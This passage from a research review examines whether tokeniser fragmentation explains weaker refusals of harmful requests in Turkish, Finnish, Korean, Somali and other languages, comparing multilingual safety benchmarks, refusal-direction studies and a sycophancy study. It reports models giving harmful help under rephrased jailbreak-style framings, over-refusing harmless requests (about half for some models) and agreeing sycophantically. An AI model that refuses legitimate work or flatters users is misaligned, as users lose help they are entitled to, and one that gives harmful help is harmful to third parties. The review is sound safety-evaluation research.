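Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training on English, it gave harmful answers to 6.16% of requests in Latvian. After training on Latvian, the rate was 8.07% in Latvian and 35% in English. Safety training in a language is therefore not always the best way to protect its speakers, at least in a small model that knows the language poorly. Latvian has nearly the same fertility as Finnish, so this is the closest RefusEU comes to testing a language like Finnish.

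*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a similar imbalance in the internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals, in tests that included Bashkir, a relative of Turkish. Patterns taken from a language in which the model already refused fairly reliably also worked in other languages, but patterns from languages with very weak refusals did not work in any language, including others where refusals were very weak.

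Other recent results are more favourable to transfer. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that training Google's Gemma 2 9B on high-resource languages alone left an unsafe-answer rate of 1.16% on a multilingual test, and that adding other languages made the transfer more stable. Neuwinger and colleagues ran the MultiJail test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU, this time starting from the normal model with its refusals intact. Its average unsafe-answer rate in nine languages fell from 3.3% to 0.0%. Eight of the nine, including Korean, are not in RefusEU. However, MultiJail and RefusEU both contain only harmful requests, so the model may also have begun to refuse harmless questions.

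### Training on 44 languages

MSafeTemp lets us check for this because it also measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several small open models in two stages, first on example answers and then with DPO. They mixed in general instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities. They tested the models on a separate set of 200 prompts, expanded into 60 languages. Each cell below gives the rate before training, after the first stage and after the second.

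| Model | Unsafe-answer rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |

The new data made all four models safer, even though they had already been through their developers' own safety training, but it also led Olmo to refuse about one harmless request in five. The second stage reduced over-refusal in every model, probably because most of its pairs taught the model to answer. For Apertus 8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs involved harmless requests. The remaining over-refusal may be somewhat overstated, because the human experts often disputed the "harmless" labels.

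Training also weakened the models' arithmetic. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Llama fell from 84.0% to 68.5% and Apertus 8B from 63.3% to 51.4%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instruction data contributed to the loss. A company with better data might avoid much of it.

Of the 60 test languages, 16 do not appear in the training data. The unsafe-answer rate fell in those too.

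| Model | 43 training languages (without English) | 16 languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

After training, the two groups differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. One of the absent languages is Basque, which is agglutinative, and Llama's rate there fell from 29.2% to 1.5%. In Zulu, which is also absent, Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. A model can therefore learn to refuse in a suffixing language without seeing any refusals in it, but this does not happen reliably in every language.

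This transfer came from training on 44 languages together, several of them agglutinative. Neuwinger and colleagues do not compare this training with training on English alone, which is probably closer to what many existing models received. The RefusEU results are more relevant to those models, and they suggest that English refusals largely carry over to other languages, but unevenly.

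## How well models refuse in suffixing languages

The fourth premise is that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in Turkish and Finnish than in English. The difference varies greatly among open models. The safest ones almost never give harmful help in Turkish or Finnish, while others give it several times as often as in English. But several of those others also refuse fewer harmless requests in Turkish and Finnish, so some may be less inclined to refuse any request in these languages, rather than worse at recognising harm.

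Good refusal behaviour has four requirements:

1. The model declines harmful requests.
2. It answers harmless ones, including those that mention weapons, drugs or other sensitive subjects.
3. Its answer is intelligible and in the user's language.
4. It makes the same decision when the user rewords the request.

A model that refuses everything meets the first requirement but fails the second. A model that writes gibberish would also score as perfectly safe on a test of the first requirement alone, because it gives no harmful help.

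### How tests miscount refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search a model's answers for phrases such as "I can't help". In Turkish, the ending of "can't help" changes with person and tense, so a search for one form can miss the others.

| Turkish | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *yardımcı olamam* | I can't help |
| *yardımcı olamıyorum* | I'm not able to help |
| *yardımcı olamayız* | we can't help |

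A program that searches for *olamam* misses refusals with other endings on the same stem and counts them as failures to refuse. Shortening the search to *olam* catches those too, but it also matches *bu doğru olamaz* "this can't be true", which is not a refusal. Finnish has a separate negative verb that changes with person, as in *en voi auttaa* "I can't help" and *emme voi auttaa* "we can't help". Other words can also come between the negative verb and the verb after it, as in *en valitettavasti voi auttaa* "unfortunately I can't help". Missed refusals make a model look less safe in Turkish or Finnish than it is.

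Many researchers instead have a language model judge whether each answer contains harmful help. This can cause the opposite error, because an empty or incoherent answer contains no harmful help and so counts as safe. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, gives harmful help with 8 and answers 20 with gibberish. Then 8% of all its answers are unsafe, but the share rises to 10% if only intelligible answers are counted.

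The two tests that Neuwinger and colleagues built for MSafeTemp treat such answers differently. One starts from 200 plain harmful requests in HarmBench, an established English test, and scores every answer. The other starts from 500 requests in a collection called WildGuardMix, nearly all of which use a framing or pretext to get round a model's safeguards. Before scoring this second test, the researchers removed empty answers, endless repetitions, echoes of the prompt and answers in which the model ran out of space while reasoning. This removed about 15% of the answers from two models in the Swiss Apertus family. Because the HarmBench test keeps such answers, it may understate how often these models fail when they produce a proper answer.

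The choice of judge may matter even more. Neuwinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B as the main judge, then had other models recheck a sample of answers. Llama 3.3 70B agreed on only 523 of 1,134 answers that the main judge had labelled unsafe. The main judge is stricter and also labels answers unsafe if they comply only partly or have legitimate uses. The two judges also agreed less often outside English. The absolute rates below could therefore be much lower with a different judge. Comparisons between languages seem more reliable, because Llama agreed in all three cases where the main judge found a model clearly less safe outside English.

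### Harmful requests in five suffixing languages

The table gives unsafe-answer rates on the HarmBench test, in which each language has roughly 2,900 versions of the 200 requests. The last column is the average over all the languages tested.

| Model | English | Turkish | Finnish | Hungarian | Estonian | Korean | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 14.1% | 16.6% | 21.9% | 20.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
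| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 19.2% | 16.9% | 24.0% | 12.7% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 9.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 11.5% | 8.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Two more models, Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave harmful answers to at most 0.6% of requests in any of these six languages. The judge may have favoured gpt-oss-20b, which belongs to the same model family, but Qwen is from a different family.

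Olmo is the clearest example of why an English test is not enough. It looks as safe as Qwen in English, but it gave harmful help with about one in seven requests in Turkish and one in six in Finnish. Gemma was safer in Turkish than in English. Size does not explain the differences between models, since Apertus 70B did worse than Apertus 8B in all of these languages except English and Korean.

Five of the six models in the table have a higher average over the five suffixing languages than over all languages. The difference is modest. Olmo averages 17.7% in the suffixing languages and 13.7% overall, while Gemma averages 4.7% and 4.2%. Some languages without long suffix chains had even higher rates, such as Albanian (25.8%) and Greek (24.4%) for Olmo.

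The rate of unsafe answers also varies by type of harm. Across all languages, Apertus 8B gave unsafe answers to 25.1% of requests for misinformation but only 3.8% of those for harassment and bullying. An overall rate of 10% therefore does not mean that a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of requests of every type.

When Neuwinger and colleagues put real Turkish or Finnish groups, institutions or events into the requests, the unsafe-answer rate fell for five of the six models in both languages and rose slightly for Apertus 8B. Apertus 70B's rate in Turkish fell from 19.2% to 7.8%. There are far fewer of these localised requests than originals, and they cover only the requests into which a local name would fit, so part of the fall may come from the choice of requests.

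### Harmless requests

The WildGuard test results are different, especially when over-refusal is considered. Each cell shows the unsafe-answer rate, then the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | English | Turkish | Finnish | Hungarian | Estonian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3 / 14.6 | 0.2 / 16.7 | 0.3 / 15.3 | 0.2 / 17.2 | 0.0 / 16.7 | 0.2 / 17.4 |
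| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3 / 42.6 | 0.4 / 50.3 | 0.4 / 49.9 | 0.5 / 50.3 | 0.4 / 47.8 | 0.4 / 48.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6 / 13.0 | 4.2 / 5.8 | 2.6 / 8.2 | 2.7 / 12.2 | 2.2 / 9.1 | 5.3 / 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 / 1.3 | 7.1 / 3.6 | 6.6 / 10.8 | 0.6 / 46.8 | 0.8 / 27.5 | 10.1 / 7.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.1 / 7.5 | 11.4 / 3.8 | 11.2 / 4.6 | 10.6 / 6.3 | 10.4 / 2.7 | 12.5 / 5.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 4.3 / 41.4 | 12.5 / 5.1 | 18.9 / 3.3 | 18.7 / 3.2 | 12.5 / 3.8 | 16.7 / 5.1 |

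In Hungarian, Llama gave harmful help with only 0.6% of harmful requests, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless ones, which makes its low unsafe-answer rate look much less impressive. In English, it refused almost no harmless requests but gave harmful help with 11.9% of harmful ones. Counting only harmful answers would make Llama look safest for Hungarian speakers, although many of them would find it close to unusable on sensitive subjects.

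Apertus 70B was roughly four times as likely to give harmful help in Finnish as in English, but it refused 3.3% of harmless requests in Finnish, compared with 41.4% in English. It may tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well in Finnish as in English, but refuse less often in Finnish.

Adding the two error rates gives a rough check on this. A model that refused at random, and gave harmful help whenever it didn't refuse a harmful request, would score about 100 however often it refused. Apertus 70B's total is 45.7 in English, 17.6 in Turkish and 22.2 in Finnish, so by this measure it did better in the two suffixing languages. Olmo's total rose from 11.6 in English to 15.2 in Turkish and 15.8 in Finnish. It refused fewer harmless requests in both, but that fall was smaller than the rise in harmful answers. Three of the six models had a higher total in Turkish than in English, and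 three had a lower one. The measure counts a needless refusal as equal to a harmful answer, which few developers would accept, but it suggests that a higher unsafe-answer rate in Turkish often reflects a general tendency to refuse less.

Qwen comes closest to meeting both requirements equally well in every language. Its over-refusal rate varied by less than three points across the six languages. It still refused about one in six harmless requests in Turkish, though only 5.7% on the HarmBench test. Gpt-oss-20b avoided harmful answers but refused half of the harmless Turkish requests. That figure excludes cases where the model used up its space on reasoning and never replied, which happened with about a quarter of harmless requests across all languages.

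The over-refusal figures are less certain than the others. The sets of harmless requests differ between languages, and experts disputed many of the labels. In a separate run with Apertus 8B, the 95% confidence interval for over-refusal in English was 25% to 43.5%. Noise of this kind is unlikely to explain the much larger differences, such as Llama's 1.3% in English and 46.8% in Hungarian.

### Reworded requests

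For each harmful request, MSafeTemp has a direct translation and two rephrased versions in each language. On the WildGuard test, models usually gave more unsafe answers to the rephrased versions than to the direct translations. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Model | English | Turkish | Finnish | Hungarian | Estonian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | +1.6 | +6.2 | +6.3 | +4.2 | +4.3 | +4.8 |
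| Apertus 8B | +0.5 | +1.2 | +4.3 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +3.8 | +3.3 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.1 | +2.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.6 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +2.8 |

Every model except Llama was more sensitive to wording in Turkish and Finnish than in English. This is partly because harmful help was more common in those two languages, and a model that rarely gives it has less room to vary. For Apertus 70B, the published averages imply that rephrasing raised the rate of harmful help from about 8.4% to 14.6% in Turkish and from about 3.2% to 4.8% in English. These increases are 6.2 and 1.6 percentage points, but relative to the starting rates they are roughly three-quarters and half, which is a much smaller difference.

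The pattern disappears on the HarmBench test, where rephrasing lowered Apertus 70B's unsafe-answer rate by 8.8 points in Hungarian and 2.0 in Finnish but raised Olmo's by 3.0 in Finnish. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that this is because a HarmBench request is a single sentence, so rephrasing mostly just rewords it. A WildGuard request is usually a long scenario, which rephrasing can change.

Small changes of detail can also change whether a model refuses. The researchers filled each sentence with up to five sets of details, such as different substances or targets. Across all languages in the HarmBench test, Olmo gave harmful help with every version of a sentence for only 1.4% of sentences, but with only some versions for 33.4%. Some of this variation is reasonable, because one set of details can be more dangerous than another. A test that tries each sentence once will miss many failures.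 Apertus 70B gave a harmful answer to 12.3% of sentences when the researchers used only the first set of details, and to 29.9% when they used all of them.

In Turkish and Finnish, adding a detail to a prompt can change not only its meaning but also a word's case ending, and therefore how the tokeniser splits that word. The published refusal rates don't separate the effect of the different split from the effect of the change in meaning.

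### Less useful answers in Korean

A model can answer a harmless request and still leave out something useful because the subject is sensitive. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure this in six languages, of which Korean is the only agglutinative one. They compared four open models with copies from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour by editing the weights. Both versions answered 300 harmless requests per language that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the edited copy's win rate:

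safety cost = share of comparisons won by the copy without refusals

extra cost in Korean = safety cost in Korean − safety cost in English

The last column of the table uses only answer pairs of similar length, in case the judge preferred longer answers. Qwen3 ran without its reasoning mode.

| Model | Cost in English | Cost in Korean | Extra cost | Extra cost, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
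| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 37.6% | +20.1 | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 40.6% | +12.2 | +9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 53.9% | +3.8 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 43.8% | −13.6 | −5.6 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safeguards consistently burden people who use other languages more than English speakers. Qwen3's results in Korean and Llama's in Chinese and Thai contradict this. For Qwen3, Yoon and colleagues argue that the burden is low because the safeguards engage less often outside English. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful requests in Korean and 6.7% in English, which fits that explanation.

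The word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma and Qwen2.5. A figure of 50% means that the two versions are equally helpful, and both models are below that in both languages, so the judge preferred the version with its safety training intact, though by a smaller margin in Korean. One possible reason for the smaller margin is that removing refusals damaged Gemma's English more than its Korean. The edited copy's answers were typically about 30% shorter than the original's in English and slightly longer in Korean. Such damage would raise the extra "cost" in Korean even if safety training had not harmed Korean answers.

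The researchers checked for this by repeating the comparison on requests with no sensitive content. Qwen2.5's disadvantage in Korean fell from 12.2 points to −1.4, which suggests that the original disadvantage came from sensitive subjects. Gemma's fell from 20.1 to 7.9, so over a third of its disadvantage appears even where safety training should hardly matter.

Outright refusals explain only part of the effect. On one of the three sets of requests, Gemma refused 11% in Korean and 15% in English, yet the safety cost was 38.2% in Korean and 21.0% in English. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more practical steps or covered more of the subject. A Korean speaker who checked a sample chose the same winner as the judge in 65 of the 74 cases where neither called a tie. This is fairly good evidence that some models' helpfulness on sensitive subjects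 differs between Korean and English in ways that counting refusals would miss.

Yoon and colleagues also trained their own pair of models, one with safety data and one without, so that they didn't have to rely on edited copies. They had to exclude Korean because these 8-billion-parameter models often wrote broken Korean, with faulty spacing between words. The larger released model in the same family wrote Korean normally.

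### Unintelligible answers in Somali

Small models fail far more often in Somali than in English. Somali, a language of the Horn of Africa with 15 to 20 million native speakers, expresses much of its grammar through suffixes. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali, along with an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A Claude model sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and "unclear", meaning incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Dahir, a native speaker, also tested the models on 50 harmless Somali requests, and the last column gives those results.

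| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

Refusals fell by 40 to 93 percentage points in Somali, but most of the missing refusals became unclear answers rather than harmful ones. The three models with the largest drops could barely answer harmless requests in Somali either, so they failed to refuse largely because they could not write the language well. Aya looks far less safe in Somali when measured by refusals (5% against 83%), but safer when measured by harmful answers (4% against 17%). It also refused about a third of the harmless Somali requests.

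Leaving out the unclear answers also changes the ranking. Qwen and Gemma each refused 86% of the harmful requests to which they gave an intelligible reply, while Llama refused only 7 of 19.

Gemma wrote the best Somali and also gave nearly all the usable harmful answers. Dahir reread the 30 answers labelled as harmful help and found that nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. A model's poor command of a language gives speakers some accidental protection, which may disappear as the model improves unless its refusals improve too.

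The study is small, and Dahir alone translated the requests, checked the judge and labelled the harmless answers. Three of the four models also ran in a compressed form that may have damaged their Somali more than their English. Rates this poor are unlikely in Turkish or Finnish, which have far more training text.

The four tokenisers differ little in fertility, however. They used between 2.20 and 2.51 tokens per Somali word, close to the 2.2 to 2.6 that current multilingual tokenisers use for Turkish. Of the four models, Gemma had the lowest fertility and refused most often in Somali, as we would expect if fragmentation weakened refusals, but Aya had the second-lowest fertility and refused least often.

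## Whether fragmentation explains the refusal failures

Fragmentation may contribute to refusal failures in some models, but there is little evidence that it is a main cause. The study that argues for it most directly relies on a correlation that a shortage of data alone could produce. Languages with nearly equal fertility can have very different unsafe-answer rates, and so can two models that share a tokeniser. Experiments that could settle the question are feasible, but nobody appears to have run them on refusals in Turkish or Finnish.

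### Scarce data as a common cause

A language with little text online usually makes up little of a tokeniser's training data, so BPE learns few merges for it and splits its words into more pieces. The model's pretraining data also contains less of the language, and developers are less likely to collect examples of refusals in it. High fertility and weak refusals would then occur together even if neither affected the other.

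Scarce data could also cause refusal failures through the tokeniser. If a model misses harmful requests because the tokeniser splits their words into unfamiliar pieces, fragmentation is a real cause and a better tokeniser would help. A new tokeniser would change little if the model misses them because it was trained on too few refusals in the language. Lundin and colleagues think both problems probably contributed to their results for African languages.

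Developers can also mistake a tokeniser fault for a data shortage. Regmi and colleagues, who found a faulty initial split in Nepali, point out that a team may misread it this way and spend its budget on more text, which cannot fix the split.

### The sycophancy study

Shah and colleagues call fertility a "structural driver" of the failures they measured. They wrote prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree, on 33 topics from diet to illegal activities. In one, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation isn't basically theft. Each prompt has two fixed answers, one that agrees and one that refuses or disagrees. The researchers translated the prompts and answers into 37 languages, had two fluent volunteers per language check the translations, and calculated which answer each of six models found more probable. Because the models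 didn't write the answers, mistakes in their grammar could not distort the results.

The table gives the share of prompts for which a model preferred the agreeing answer.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages nearly absent from instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
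| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M performed almost the same in the first two groups. Shah and colleagues describe both tokenisers as built to handle Indian scripts efficiently, and most of the low-resource languages are Indian. Both models did much worse in the last group, where Shah and colleagues say fertility rises steeply. We would expect this pattern if fragmentation caused sycophancy.

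Training data could also explain this pattern. In their results section, Shah and colleagues attribute the same two exceptions to the coverage of the training data, and only later to the vocabulary. The correlations do not support the vocabulary explanation either. Fertility and sycophancy were strongly correlated in the general-purpose models but not in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which Shah and colleagues attribute to those two models' custom vocabularies. But they measured fertility with each model's own tokeniser, so if a better vocabulary reduced sycophancy by reducing fertility, both would fall together and the correlation would remain.

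Their regression, which leaves out fertility, is also weaker than it looks. Adding language family and script to resource tier raised the share of variation explained from 32–72%, depending on the model, to 61–91%. But the 38 languages belong to ten families and use 18 scripts. If each family and script had its own term in the regression, random labels would be expected to explain about two-thirds of the remaining variation. The real labels explained 42–67% of it. The result would be more meaningful if the scripts were grouped into broader categories. Turkish is the only Turkic language in the set, so a separate term for its family would fit Turkish perfectly whatever its sycophancy rate.

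Shah and colleagues measure fertility as tokens per word and define a word as the text between two spaces. That definition does not suit Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which do not put spaces between words, so their figures are closer to tokens per phrase. These three languages are in the five-language group with the most sycophancy.

### How splitting can change the score

The study's scoring method is itself sensitive to how the tokeniser splits words. To decide which answer a model prefers, Shah and colleagues average the log-probability of each answer over its tokens:

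score = (sum of log-probabilities of the answer's tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

The number of tokens can reverse the result. In this invented example, the model gives each answer the same total probability under both tokenisers.

| Answer | Total log-probability | Tokens with few splits | Score | Tokens with many splits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | −30 | 12 | −2.50 | 24 | −1.25 |
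| Refusing | −26 | 11 | −2.36 | 18 | −1.44 |

The answer with the score closer to zero is treated as the more likely one. By this measure, refusal appears more likely when the tokeniser makes few splits and agreement appears more likely when it makes many, although the refusing answer as a whole is more probable in both cases.

This might happen systematically, because an agreeing answer tends to repeat the user's words. In the tax example, it repeats "taxation", "theft" and "smart people", while the refusing answer repeats less. Once a word has appeared in the prompt, a model can easily predict its later pieces, so splitting the word adds easy tokens that improve the average. A model could then look more sycophantic in a heavily fragmented language without being any more willing to agree. Scoring whole answers would be a useful check, though it favours shorter answers.

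Scoring per byte doesn't fully solve the problem. Meister compared tokenisers trained on 30 languages with others trained on only six well-resourced ones. The six-language tokenisers encoded other languages less efficiently, yet gave slightly better scores per byte on a broad multilingual test. In languages the model had not been trained on, these tokenisers split text into short, common fragments. The model's predictions for those fragments were cautious, so they were penalised less than confident mistakes would have been.

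### From sycophancy to refusals

Even if fertility and sycophancy were soundly linked, that would be only weak evidence about refusals in Turkish or Finnish. The gap between languages was about the same on all topics, whereas we would expect it to be widest on dangerous ones if fragmentation stopped a model from recognising danger. Mistral's gap between the first and last groups was 28.8 percentage points on safety-critical topics and 29.0 on neutral ones. This suggests a general effect of unfamiliar languages, or of the scoring method, rather than a failure of refusal.

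Languages written in the Latin alphabet also showed less sycophancy than the others in the regression, while the Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts were associated with more. Turkish and Finnish both use the Latin alphabet. Shah and colleagues put Turkish in the high-resource group, where sycophancy was generally lowest, but their tables give only the group's average and no separate figure for Turkish. The study did not include Finnish.

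### Fertility and data in one regression

A fairer test would include both fertility and the amount of data. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) ran such a test in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, but they measured a model's internal activity rather than its refusals. They studied Qwen3 32B in 31 languages, including Korean but not Turkish or Finnish. In each language, they recorded the model's activity while it answered 50 questions as itself, and again while it played 30 roles such as a hacker or a shaman. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that separates the ordinary assistant from the roles.

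They then compared each language's direction with the English one, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.85 for languages with more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, 0.78 for those with between 0.1% and 1%, and 0.58 for those with less. The two states were also further apart in languages with more web text. Noise could explain part of the difference, but in Swahili, the language least like English on this measure, the directions from two separate runs scored 0.89 against each other and only 0.38 against English.

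When Yoo and colleagues added fertility to the analysis, web share remained a significant predictor of both the direction and the distance, while fertility was significant for only one of them. Training data therefore seems to matter beyond any effect of the tokeniser, and fertility may have a smaller, separate effect. However, the direction concerns role-play, so the result is at best indirect evidence about refusals. Web share is also only a rough proxy for Qwen's training data, which its developers have not published.

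### Languages with similar fertility

Krasnodębska and colleagues' refusal tests and Ovcharov's fertility measurements cover many of the same languages. The table combines the two sets of results for the six low-resource languages in RefusEU. The last three columns give unsafe-answer rates.

| Language | Mean fertility | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.25 | 2.25% | 5.21% | 1.43% |
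| Czech | 2.28 | 12.95% | 11.79% | 3.57% |
| Slovenian | 2.28 | 33.65% | 23.36% | 5.14% |
| Slovak | 2.45 | 12.15% | 16.36% | 3.71% |
| Lithuanian | 2.86 | 15.40% | 22.29% | 3.93% |
| Latvian | 2.97 | 34.55% | 20.71% | 4.43% |

Polish, Czech and Slovenian are related, share an alphabet and need almost the same number of tokens per word. Yet Llama gave harmful answers 15 times as often in Slovenian as in Polish. It also did about as badly in Slovenian as in Latvian, which needs 30% more tokens per word. The amount of training data is a more likely explanation than fragmentation, since Slovenian has far fewer speakers than Polish and much less text online.

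The size of the Slavic gap is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives different rates for what appears to be the same model: 13.21% in Polish, 21.11% in Czech and 29.54% in Slovenian. By these figures, the Slovenian rate is just over twice the Polish rate. The languages still rank in the same order, as they do for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the gap is more than fourfold.

The fertility figures are also averages over six tokenisers, not measurements from the models in the table. Individual tokenisers range from 1.88 to 2.60 in Polish and from 2.02 to 2.57 in Slovenian. Even if Llama's tokeniser had the lowest Polish figure and the highest Slovenian one, Slovenian would need only 37% more tokens per word than Polish. That difference could explain the whole gap only if refusals were extremely sensitive to fertility, and the Latvian result suggests they are not.

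Equal fertility does not rule out the other kinds of fragmentation. A tokeniser might cut Slovenian words in worse places than Polish ones, or into tokens that the model has rarely seen. The effect of rare tokens is hard to separate from that of scarce data, because a token is rare when the training text contains few examples of it.

Across all 12 languages in RefusEU, the rank correlation between fertility and Llama's unsafe-answer rate is about 0.78. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between six large western European languages, which have low fertility and plenty of data, and six smaller ones, which have higher fertility and less data. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that fragmentation is the main problem.

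The two Qwen models share a tokeniser, but the larger one gave far fewer harmful answers in all six languages, as did the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models. A developer can therefore remove most of the gap without changing the tokeniser.

Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian show no consistent pattern either. Fertility rises from Hungarian to Estonian to Finnish. In the HarmBench test by Neuwinger and colleagues, Olmo's rate of unsafe answers fell across the three languages in that order, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose.

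### Bashkir and Tajik, Korean and Japanese

If long suffix chains weakened refusals, a model should refuse harmful requests less often in an agglutinative language than in a non-agglutinative one with equally little data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* allows one such comparison, between Bashkir, which is agglutinative, and Tajik, a relative of Persian that is not. Both are written in Cyrillic and belong to class 1 on a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources. The study tested Qwen 2.5 14B on harmful requests in five languages. The last column of the table shows how clearly the model separates harmful from harmless requests internally, which the next part explains.

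| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused | Internal separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The model failed slightly more often in Tajik than in Bashkir. Across the five languages, the failure rate closely follows resource class.

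This is good evidence against agglutination as the cause, but weaker evidence against fragmentation, because the study did not measure fertility. Qwen's tokeniser may split both languages heavily. Ovcharov found that the Qwen 3 tokeniser produced 3.62 tokens per word in Ukrainian, the most of the six tokenisers he tested. It would probably split Belarusian heavily too, since Belarusian is closely related to Ukrainian and also uses Cyrillic. Yet the model refused three-quarters of the harmful requests in Belarusian.

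The rates in the table also count every answer that is not a refusal, including any gibberish. For Belarusian, counting only harmful answers lowered the rate from 24.7% to 16%. The difference could be larger in Bashkir and Tajik, as it was for small models in Somali. Google's translation service produced the translated requests, and the researcher who checked the Bashkir ones had a background in Turkish but was not fluent in Bashkir.

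Korean and Japanese provide better support for the fragmentation argument. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. In every model, Korean and Japanese had the most failures after Yoruba, and they were the only agglutinative languages in the set.

| Model | English | Russian | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean |
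|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.8% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% |

A general shortage of text is unlikely to explain the Japanese results, because Japanese, like Russian and German, accounts for more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl. Missing safety data could still be a cause, since Meta's list of eight supported languages for Llama 3.1 includes Thai but not Korean or Japanese. In Qwen, Thai's results are close to those of the other two. Korean and Japanese have their own scripts, so their results may not carry over to Turkish and Finnish, but they are still the clearest sign that well-resourced suffixing languages can do unusually badly.

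### How models separate harmful requests

Before refusing a request, a model has to distinguish it from a harmless one. Wang and colleagues looked for this distinction in the internal activity of the same three models, at the layer where the refusal signal was clearest. Each request corresponds to a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the model distinguishes the two kinds well, harmful requests lie close together and far from harmless ones. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which for one request is

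(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

where a is its average distance to requests of the same kind and b its average distance to requests of the other kind. The average over all requests is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
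| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model. Harmful requests that the models failed to refuse lay between the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation between the groups is a key reason for refusal failures outside English.

Fragmentation could weaken separation if a model never fully reassembles the words that make a request harmful. But separation can also become much weaker with little fragmentation. German has an average fertility of only 1.76, yet in Llama it has the lowest separation score of the five languages.

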